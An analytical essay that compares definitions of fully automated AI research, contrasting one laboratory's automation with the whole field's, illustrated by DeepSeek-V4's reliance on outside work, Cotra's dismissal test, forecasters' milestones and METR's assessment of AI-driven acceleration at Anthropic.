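# Fully automated AI research: one laboratory or the whole field?

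## What a laboratory makes itself and what it takes from outside

Fully automated AI research is a hypothetical condition in which AI systems improve AI systems without needing human researchers. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion", a phrase forecasters still use for a loop in which better AI speeds up the making of better AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

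In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) define AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes work that makes the systems cheaper to train and run, since a developer can spend the savings on a stronger model. They call automation full when AI systems drive the entire process. They leave open whose process this is, and elsewhere write of research and development at the level of "an organization or ecosystem of organizations".

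A laboratory here means one organisation that develops frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The field is all the laboratories together with the universities, open-source projects and vendors whose work contributes to AI progress. Discussions of automation often leave out the field. The forum post *Four views of AI automation*, for example, distinguishes the model, the researcher, the laboratory and the economy, but not the field. Chips, electric power, finance and legal approval also limit what any laboratory can do, but the subject here is research and software.

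### The work inside a laboratory

The most detailed public list of what AI researchers do comes from the research institute Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho took as their model O\*NET, a database that describes about a thousand American jobs task by task, and drew up more than sixty tasks for AI research alone. They grouped the tasks into six phases, which OpenAI lists as follows:

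- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the serving of models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and external work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each phase has inputs and outputs. A run, for example, might take a benchmark and its supporting software as input and produce a set of results. Epoch AI also rates every task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). OpenAI used the phases to sort the work that its researchers give to coding agents. By mid-August 2026, these agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, although people still set the priorities.

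The taxonomy describes the workflow of a frontier AI company and includes outside work only as something the company's staff analyse. An earlier interview study that Toner and colleagues summarise does the same, with "studying other work" as one of its six categories. Neither scheme covers the people who produce that other work. If every task on Epoch AI's list reached a rating of 5, the company could do without its researchers, but we could conclude nothing about the university group whose paper they had been reading.

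### One project from idea to finished model

The easiest way to see how much a laboratory takes from outside is to look at a single project. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek documented one at length in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on a family of models. The largest has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The six phases are a convenient order for describing the project, though they overlap in practice.

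DeepSeek decided to reduce the computation needed to process very long inputs. Its models are based on the Transformer, a published architecture in which the computation for attention (the step that relates each piece of text to the others) grows with the square of the text's length. Long inputs had become more valuable because models that reason at length before answering had proved so effective, a development DeepSeek credits to OpenAI as well as to its own earlier work. Outside research therefore contributed to the project before any design work began.

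The central design was DeepSeek's own. It compresses the stored record of earlier text, merging every 4 tokens (word fragments) into one entry in some layers and every 128 in others. With an input of a million tokens, the largest model needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and 10% of the memory for that record. Around this core DeepSeek placed several methods that other people had published. One was Hyper-Connections, a 2025 proposal for widening the channel that carries signals from layer to layer. Its rule is

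$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $X_l$ is a bundle of parallel signals entering layer $l$ (four of them in DeepSeek-V4) and $F_l$ is the layer's own computation. The matrix $A_l$ mixes the bundle into a single input for the layer, $C_l$ spreads the result back over the bundle, and $B_l$ carries the old signals forward. DeepSeek took over the whole equation and then found that training often became unstable with many layers stacked up. Its remedy was to restrict $B_l$ to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix cannot amplify a signal, and neither can a product of many such matrices. To enforce the restriction DeepSeek used the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, another import, which rescales columns and rows in turn, here twenty times over.

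The optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters, has a similar history. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the model because training converged faster and more stably with it. Outside researchers had published Muon in 2024 and extended it in 2025. It adjusts each update to be roughly the same size in every direction. DeepSeek rewrote the numerical routine for this step and kept an older published optimiser, AdamW, for the remaining parameters. For the last stage of training, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and merged them into one using on-policy distillation, a method from the literature. In this method, a student model generates its own text and learns from how its teachers, here the specialist models, would have continued it.

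DeepSeek used outside software to build the system. Its code extends PyTorch, an open-source framework, but the design would have needed hundreds of small separate operations on the chip if it had been written directly in PyTorch. DeepSeek replaced most of these with larger fused operations written in TileLang, a specialised programming language with its own developer community, and connected TileLang to Z3, a logic solver from 2008, to check the arithmetic of its array indices. It replaced Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, with its own library, DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS could not guarantee that a given input yields bit-for-bit the same output wherever it sits in a batch. The training data, more than 32 trillion tokens, included web pages, code and scientific papers, most of which people outside DeepSeek presumably wrote.

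During the run, the training error repeatedly jumped. DeepSeek found two remedies that worked, but could not fully explain why. The first, which DeepSeek developed itself, computes part of the model's internal routing from slightly older parameters. The second caps the values inside a component called SwiGLU, and DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication for it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone can download, mentions such a cap in a footnote. This footnote from an American competitor may have helped the Chinese laboratory steady its training run less than a year later. DeepSeek then published both remedies and invited others to explore them.

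DeepSeek's analysis depended on outsiders at nearly every step. It measured its models mainly on benchmarks that other people had written, and checked formal mathematics with Lean, an open-source proof checker. To compare its results with those of rival models, it had to query those models over the internet, and it left some entries blank because the services for two of them were too busy to answer. DeepSeek released the model's parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and an important piece of its code on GitHub, so that other laboratories could use them in turn.

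OpenAI's two gpt-oss models follow the same pattern. OpenAI trained them in PyTorch, used the published FlashAttention algorithms to save memory, and used another published method, YaRN, to extend the length of text they can handle. Its own contributions included the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), filters for hazardous material in the training data, and reinforcement learning techniques close to those behind its commercial model o3. Both examples are openly released models, though, and laboratories publish much less about their closed ones. A list of borrowed parts also doesn't measure how much each part contributed. DeepSeek could probably have done without some of them, or reinvented them in a few weeks.

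### Stock and flow

A laboratory uses both a stock and a flow of outside work. The stock is the work that already exists, such as published papers, released source code and benchmarks. A laboratory can copy this work and keep using it even if the outsiders stop working. The equation for Hyper-Connections, for example, would be just as usable if its inventors retired. The flow is the work that outsiders are still producing, such as new methods, software fixes, versions for new hardware and harder tests. It would end if they stopped working.

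DeepSeek's next model gives an example of the flow over a few months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, three months after the V4 report, describes a change to Muon. A model's attention consists of many parallel units called heads. The ordinary version of Muon treats the parameters of all the heads as one block, while the new version adjusts each head separately. DeepSeek observed better results and cites two other 2026 models, GLM 5 and Kimi-K3, as having confirmed the advantage. The citation does not establish that DeepSeek got the idea from its rivals, and DeepSeek also made the comparison itself. But it got two further checks on models it had not paid to train, whereas a laboratory with only the stock would have to run such checks with its own computing budget.

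A laboratory also relies on outsiders for routine work, such as finding faults in benchmarks and maintaining software. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks in the V4 report, had faults in its test environments. The developers of GLM-5.1 had noted them, and DeepSeek reported a score on a verified subset alongside its result on the original benchmark. DeepSeek also works closely with the TileLang community to develop the language, which much of DeepSeek's code now uses. If that community stopped work, DeepSeek would still have the existing version of TileLang but would have to maintain it alone.

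The distinction is less clear for services. A laboratory can download every public repository on GitHub, but it still relies on people outside to keep the site running. It also relies on outsiders to run rivals' models that it can reach only over the internet.

A laboratory can do some of the work it would otherwise take from outside. DeepGEMM is an example, and an AI workforce large enough to replace the research staff might do much more of this work. How much more is an open question, because the workforce would have to make discoveries as well as do maintenance, and nobody can list in advance the discoveries that outsiders would have made.

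### Three readings of "full automation"

Once stock and flow are separate, the phrase "full automation" can mean at least three things:

- Laboratory-level automation: one laboratory's research continues at near its former pace without its own human researchers, while people outside keep working. The laboratory has both the stock and the flow.
- Laboratory-level automation on the stock alone: the same laboratory, again without its researchers, keeps up its pace although no new outside work reaches it.
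- Field-level automation: AI progress continues at near its former pace with no human researchers or engineers anywhere in the field.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the first two are. Suppose that a laboratory's yearly progress is 100 units, of which 60 come from its own staff and 40 from that year's outside work. AI systems that exactly match the staff keep the laboratory at 100 on the first reading. On the second they leave it at 60, and to get back to 100 they would have to produce two-thirds more than the staff ever did. (Real contributions do not simply add up, since a new optimiser is worth nothing until somebody fits it into a training run, so the numbers are good only for the direction of the effect.)

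Field-level automation is not necessarily the most demanding of the three for a single laboratory. In an automated field, AI systems at many organisations keep producing the flow, using everyone's computers, whereas a laboratory on the stock alone has to make up for the missing flow with its own computers. Automating a laboratory on the stock alone more readily implies field-level automation than the reverse, because if a laboratory at the frontier could hold its pace that way, the frontier would keep moving even if every human in the field stopped work. Laboratory-level automation in the first sense implies neither of the others. AI systems might learn one company's codebase and habits well enough to replace its staff and still be poor substitutes for the academics and open-source maintainers the company relies on.

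The choice of reading can change forecast dates, because the first condition could be met well before either of the others. It also affects claims that one developer could pull ahead. A leader that still needs the outside flow of research shares that part of its progress with any rival that can read the same papers. A leader that can rely on the existing stock could stop publishing and lose much less if others did the same. The choice also affects the data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes estimates that measure research effort by counting papers, because these counts miss what academic work contributes to the laboratories.

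## Ajeya Cotra's dismissal test, applied to one company and to the field

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, proposed a test for full automation in her predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The test applies to whichever AI company is in the lead on a given date. If that company dismissed all its "members of technical staff", a job title that covers both researchers and engineers, and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, Cotra counts its AI research and development as fully automated, or nearly so. She gave a 10% chance that the leading company would meet this test by the end of 2026. At the time of writing, she thought progress without the technical staff would "basically grind to a halt".

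The test is hypothetical, so no company has to dismiss anyone. Cotra calls the 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary" and notes that a smaller number would make the milestone more extreme. A company can pass even if dismissing its researchers would slow it by almost a quarter, so they may still be of some use. In Cotra's picture of such a company, people set broad goals worth several person-years of work, such as finding optimisers that learn from less data, and teams of thousands of AI agents run the experiments.

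Cotra's test dismisses the staff of only one company. University researchers, open-source maintainers, vendors and rival laboratories all keep working, so it tests automation at the level of a single laboratory. Measuring the company's progress also depends on outsiders. In the same predictions, Cotra expected AI systems to succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, and added that METR, which is separate from the company, would have to write new tasks to measure this. If everyone in the field stopped work, the leading company's scores would eventually approach the maximum on existing benchmarks, and it would be hard to tell a real slowdown from a shortage of harder questions.

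### From a company to a sector

Cotra returned to the definition later in 2026, again on Planned Obsolescence. For people who expect powerful AI within a few years, she wrote, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She then set out three milestones for a whole sector of the economy:

- Adequacy: the loss from removing all humans first falls below 100%, so that machines make some progress alone, however slowly.
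- Parity: removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans.
- Supremacy: the sector would produce more if the humans left.

Cotra says that no major sector has ever reached adequacy. Tractors produce nothing without farmers, even though farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without tractors. Chess is at the other end of the scale, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong program.

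The milestones are easier to compare in symbols. Let $P(H,A)$ be the rate of progress with humans and AIs both at work, and write 0 for whichever group has left. Then

$$\text{adequacy: } P(0,A)>0 \qquad \text{parity: } P(0,A)>P(H,0) \qquad \text{supremacy: } P(0,A)>P(H,A)$$

and the dismissal test is $P(0,A)>0.75\,P(H,A)$. Cotra places the dismissal test somewhat beyond parity. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definitions. An organisation that would lose 20% without its humans and 10% without its AIs passes the dismissal test and falls short of parity. If it would lose 40% without its humans and 60% without its AIs, it has reached parity and fails the dismissal test.

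In the predictions, $H$ was the technical staff of the leading company, but in the later post it is everyone in the sector. Cotra imagines that magic stops all humans from doing any AI research or engineering, and expects that today's agents would get stuck and progress would end within weeks. She treats the company test as a point on the sector's scale without mentioning the difference. The two tests are sure to give the same answer only if the leading company gets nothing of value from outside, or if AIs could take over the outsiders' work without any loss.

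Cotra thinks that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. Those dates are for the whole field, so the leading company could pass its own dismissal test earlier.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* extends the question to all of humanity. In it, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. In the predictions for 2026, she gave it a 2.5% chance by the end of the year, a quarter of the figure for the dismissal test. But such systems would also have to repair their own hardware and run their own power supply, so the lower figure reflects much more than the number of researchers who have left.

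### A worked example

Whether a company passes the test can depend on work done outside the company. Suppose the leading laboratory gains 10 units of progress a year, 7 from its own research and 3 from work that people elsewhere publish or release. It dismisses its technical staff, and AIs do their work at 65% of the old rate. The laboratory's own research now yields 4.55 units. With the 3 units from outside, total progress is 7.55 units, a slowdown of 24.5%, so the company passes.

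If the outside flow stops as well, progress falls to 4.55 units, a slowdown of 54.5%, and the company fails the test by a wide margin even though its AIs are as good as before. If AIs replace the outsiders too, again at 65% of the old rate, outside work brings in 1.95 units. The total is then 6.5 units, and the slowdown of 35% is still too large to pass.

In general, if AIs keep up a fraction $a$ of the staff's old rate and a fraction $b$ of the outside contribution remains, progress is

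$$P = 7a + 3b$$

and the laboratory needs more than 7.5 to pass. While outsiders keep working ($b=1$), AIs that manage a little over 64% of the staff's rate are enough. With AIs in everyone's place ($b=a$), they need more than 75%. If nothing new arrives from outside ($b=0$), they have to outdo the dismissed staff by more than 7%.

The required rate also depends on how much of its progress the laboratory makes itself. If its own research accounts for a share $s$ of the total and the outsiders keep working, the AIs must exceed $1 - 0.25/s$ of the staff's rate. At a share of one half, they must exceed 50%. A laboratory that makes less than a quarter of its own progress would pass with no AI, because it could lose its entire staff and still keep more than 75% of its pace. Cotra reduces this problem by choosing the leading company, which presumably copies less than its followers do. Still, we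 can't tell from the percentage alone whether a laboratory scores well because its AIs are good or because outsiders share their work.

### When inside and outside work depend on each other

The example leads to the absurd result that a laboratory with no AI passes the test because it adds the laboratory's contribution to that of outside work, although outside work is worth little without staff to use it. Cotra similarly points out that people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive, so the loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100%. The same is true of a laboratory and the work done outside it.

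One way to represent this is to multiply the contributions, $P = 10\,a^{0.7}b^{0.3}$. A stricter way is to let the smaller contribution determine $P$, so that $P = 10\min(a,b)$. This fits a case where every outside method needs one unit of inside work to be useful, and vice versa. The results below are for AIs at 65%.

| | Added | Multiplied | Scarcer one sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff dismissed, outsiders keep working | 7.55 | 7.40 | 6.50 |
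| Staff dismissed, outside flow stops | 4.55 | 0 | 0 |
| AIs replace staff and outsiders | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 |

Only the first figure, 7.55, is above 7.5. When the two kinds of work depend on each other, the company fails its own test even with the outsiders still at work, because weaker inside research also makes less use of what comes in from outside. The zeros are too low, because the laboratory would still have the stock. If the stock supplied a third of the usual outside contribution, the multiplied version would give 5.3 units.

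It isn't obvious which column is most realistic. DeepSeek had to rewrite part of the Muon optimiser before using it at scale, which looks like a case of complements. It also replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own, which looks more like substitution. A laboratory probably has plenty of both, but nobody has measured the proportions.

Dependence on outsiders matters even more if the AIs are faster than the people they replace. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. The essay reports that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once AI was writing most of the code. Waiting for work from outside the company can have the same effect. If a laboratory spends seven months working on a project and another three waiting for outside results, the project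 takes ten months. If AIs do the inside work ten times as fast, it takes 3.7 months, which is 2.7 times as fast overall. However fast the AIs become, the project can't speed up more than 3.3 times until the outsiders speed up too.

### The unit in other definitions

Forecasters mostly define the automation of research for one company, though their wording sometimes suggests the whole field. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a milestone called Automated Coder: an AI that can replace "the project's entire coding staff", where the project is a single organisation trying to build artificial general intelligence. The exact test assumes the AI is available in the present day. A company that had replaced all its human coders with the AI would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, using no more than 5%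 of its computing power to run the replacements. This is Cotra's parity, restricted to the coders of one company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) words the milestone as a preference, with the leading company one that "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding".

The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, goes beyond coding to research taste, the ability to choose good directions and learn the right things from experiments. The exact test again concerns one project, although the AI Futures Project's description of the milestone as "making all human researchers obsolete" sounds like a claim about the field. The AI's taste must match what the project would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. It may use 1% of the company's computing power for this, on top of the 5% for coding. In November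 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this milestone will likely arrive in 2027. They now describe it, roughly, as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

These comparisons have an advantage over the dismissal test because the company gets the same outside work whether it keeps its AIs or its people. In the worked example, the 3 outside units would appear on both sides and cancel out, so the result wouldn't depend on how much outside work the company uses. The advantage lasts only while the outsiders keep working, and reaching either milestone doesn't show what would happen if they stopped. An older milestone, the superhuman coder in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, was also tied to one company and was much more demanding. The company had to be able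 to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it had research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a wider unit in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define ASARA, or "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", as systems that could do the job of anyone who works remotely on research and development at "companies advancing the state of the art for AI". The plural includes all the frontier laboratories but leaves out universities, open-source projects and most vendors. But Eth and Davidson then describe a feedback loop with "humans completely cut out of the cycle", and they use data on researchers across the field to estimate how hard further progress becomes. In effect, they define the AI by what it can do inside frontier companies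 and then treat it as replacing researchers throughout the field. This is harmless if people who can be replaced at those companies can also be replaced everywhere else, but Eth and Davidson don't argue that they can.

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, considers the AI system rather than the company using it. It describes a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", but doesn't specify what outside work the system may use. A model would seem to qualify whether it designed its successor using PyTorch and last month's university papers or worked everything out itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also put the chance of a model "fully training its successor" by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Read literally, that is an easier milestone, because a model could carry out the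 whole training run on a human design.

### Automating any company and automating all of them

AIs might be skilled enough to replace the researchers at every laboratory but too expensive to replace them all at the same time. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws this distinction while trying to make precise what Anthropic means by "powerful AI". Redwood expects such AI to be able to do nearly all the remote research work of "any given single company" in most scientific fields, but there might not be enough computing power to do it at all those companies at once.

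Redwood Research also mentions a weaker possibility, that if progress depends on the variety of minds in a large company, an AI might be able to do any one job there but still need a lot of human help to run the whole company's research. Success at replacing single researchers would then be little evidence that AI could replace all of the company's researchers, just as success at one company is little evidence that it could do the same across the field.

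The AI Futures Project makes the same distinction in defining a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it need only automate a tenth of them at a time, using half of the country's computing power for AI. At that rate, automating all of them at once would take about five times the country's total.

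Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers used to train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this may rise to many millions within a few years. But the first AIs able to do the work might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. That might be enough to staff a frontier laboratory but not the whole field, since Forethought puts the number of people doing AI software research worldwide at perhaps hundreds of thousands. Eth and Davidson expect the thinking time required to fall quickly, so the period in which AIs could replace any one laboratory's staff but not everyone's may be short.

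How short depends partly on whom we count. Eth and Davidson add that the vast majority of those hundreds of thousands are not working on state-of-the-art capabilities. Cotra writes that only thousands of researchers are advancing AI today. The number of people whose work a frontier laboratory would miss is somewhere between the two counts, but nobody has a list of them.

Who owns the computers also matters. The AI Futures Project's allowances of 5% and 1% are shares of a frontier company's computing power. A university department that set aside the same shares of its own machines could run very few agents. Replacing its researchers would therefore require computing power from somebody else, quite possibly a company with better uses for it.

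### Company or field

The case for applying the test to one company is mainly practical, because a company has a payroll, a codebase and records of what its agents did. Anthropic, for example, could report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. Nobody can collect comparable records for thousands of universities, vendors and volunteer projects.

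But these figures don't answer Cotra's question. If staff really produce four times as much with AI, removing the AI would cut their output by 75%, but the loss from removing the staff could still be 20% or 100%. Similarly, farmers' heavy dependence on tractors doesn't show that tractors could farm alone. To learn more, a company would have to try the dismissal on a small scale, say by sending a team on leave for a month and giving its project to agents.

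Anthropic has published something close to this. In April 2026 it had Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

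Mainly the company itself can observe the result of the company test. Evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, according to Toner and colleagues. Fortune (2026) found OpenAI's September account of its own progress unusually detailed.

Unlike a field, a company also has managers who decide whether to hire, when to let agents work unsupervised and what precautions to take first. This difference creates a problem for Eth and Davidson's proposal that companies commit not to build, without special precautions, systems that would speed up software progress "across the entire field of research" beyond some threshold, for example five times the recent pace. A company can keep such a promise only if it can predict how its system will affect everyone else's research, and it can't learn that from its own records.

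The case for testing the whole field is that it counts all human work. A company can improve its score on the dismissal test by moving people off its payroll. If the AIs at the laboratory in the worked example manage only 55% of the staff's rate, progress after the dismissal is 6.85, and the laboratory fails. But if it had first transferred 2 of its 7 units of research to a vendor whose human employees do the same work, its own research would account for 5 units and outside work for 5. Progress after the dismissal would then be 2.75 plus 5, or 7.75, and the laboratory would pass, even though no AI had improved and all the human researchers outside the laboratory were still working. A test for the whole field would prevent this, since the vendor's staff would have to leave too.

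A claim that AI progress no longer needs human researchers has to be tested on the whole field, even though the field is hard to observe. The company test is still useful as a warning, because it can detect a large change while most of the field's human researchers are still working. The company test would be more informative if forecasters stated, alongside the 25% figure, how much of the company's progress they think comes from outside and whether contractors count as staff.

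How much sooner a company would pass the test than the field depends on whether AIs are as good at the outsiders' work as at the staff's. If they are, the thresholds in the worked example are 64% of the human rate for the company and 75% for the field, and AIs that improve quickly might go from the first to the second in months. But a company's agents can learn from its codebase, records and staff's corrections, and may do much worse at outside work such as finding a new architecture or maintaining software for thousands of strangers. If AIs reach 70% of the human rate on the staff's work but only 20% on the outsiders', the laboratory comfortably passes its own test with 7.9 units, but would have 5.5 if the outsiders left too.

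## METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

Nobody has tried the dismissal test on a real company. It is easier to measure how fast a company's models improve while people and AI both work on them, and to compare that pace with earlier years. METR made this comparison in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, and estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

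METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two to three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics from each stage of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

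Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic therefore believes that its progress could spill over to rivals who read about its research.

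### The estimate

The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which allows comparison of models tested on different benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how the two versions differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps on its own), while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

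METR dated the models in its analysis by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which allowed it to include models that the company never released. It then compared two slopes:

$$\frac{\text{AECI points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{AECI points gained per year, March 2024 to October 2025}} \approx 1.9$$

At that ratio, one recent year brought almost two years' worth of earlier progress. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the rate of progress.

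METR's overall judgment of "about twice" also draws on the redacted evidence and applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. Most of the team agreed with it, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased internal models make a lasting change more plausible. However, Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

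*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. With a ratio of 1.9, AI alone would account for 80% of the additional 0.9, raising the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

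### What a company's progress includes

A model's benchmark score depends on everything its developers used to build it, including what they took from elsewhere. If a university publishes a better optimiser, a vendor sells a better dataset or a rival describes a training method that works, Anthropic's next model may score higher on AECI, just as it would after a discovery by Anthropic itself.

The laboratory in the earlier example gained 7 units a year from its own research and 3 from outside. Suppose its measured progress doubles, from 10 units to 20. The doubling is compatible with quite different changes inside the laboratory:

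| Outside contribution now | Laboratory's own contribution now | Speed-up of the laboratory's own research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (unchanged) | 17 | 2.4 times |
| 6 (doubled) | 14 | 2.0 times |
| 9 (tripled) | 11 | 1.6 times |

Outside work can therefore bias the estimate in either direction. If the outsiders haven't sped up, a doubling of total progress understates the laboratory's own speedup. AI may also account for part of the outside contribution, since academics and open-source maintainers use coding agents too. METR's 80% could then be right about AI even if people outside Anthropic were using some of that AI.

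One way to separate the two contributions is to look at another laboratory that can read the same papers and use the same software. Suppose its progress rises from 10 units to 13 over the same period. If its own research has not slowed and both laboratories benefit equally from outside work, then the outside contribution grew by at most 3 units, and at least 7 of the first laboratory's 10 additional units must come from its own work. The method has three weaknesses: the second laboratory also uses AI, the first may be better at using outside ideas, and the outside work may include discoveries that leaked from the first.

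When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, but METR did not use the other developers as a control group. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Both explanations concern measurement, but the other developers may in fact have accelerated less, even though they had much the same outside work available. In that case, most of Anthropic's additional speed would be its own. The combined figure can't be used to distinguish between these three explanations because it mixes Anthropic's models with the rest. The summaries of the assessment by Bot Mutiny, Lorica and Brinsa include no estimate of how much Anthropic benefited from outside work.

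AI progress has accelerated across many laboratories before. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, around the time that models trained to reason at length appeared. Those models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. An evaluator who studied a single company during that shift might have credited that company with an acceleration that was also happening elsewhere. The baseline in METR's study may have a similar problem. If Anthropic was slow before late 2025 because it was late to adopt a widely known method, part of the later rise would be catching up. This is speculation, but the published figures don't rule it out.

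Anthropic could also check internally by listing every change since October 2025 that made its models better or cheaper, noting where each idea came from, and training small models without the borrowed ideas. The result would be imprecise, because methods often work only in combination and findings from small models don't always hold for large ones. Nobody outside the company could do this, and the list would be the kind of information that Anthropic redacts.

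### The companies' own figures

Companies have published much larger numbers than METR's factor of two, but these describe the work of their staff. Anthropic reported that Claude's share of the code passed 80% in May, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It added that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless concluded that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public.

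The staff survey, in which the median response was four times the output, is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward interpretation, which is that Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost its AI and all its technical employees did four hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to its sample size, its coarse questions and how they were framed, adding that people are bad at judging such gains.

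METR's own survey gave lower numbers. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and the increase in speed at 3 times (METR, 2026). METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew of past research in which people overestimated their gains. By October, Anthropic's staff were giving an average answer of about 12 times in informal Slack polls about the company's most capable internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

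OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday means that agents account for about 76% of the total time worked. An agent's day may yield a finished experiment or nothing useful. The share can rise because agents have become better or because they have become cheap enough to run on unimportant tasks.

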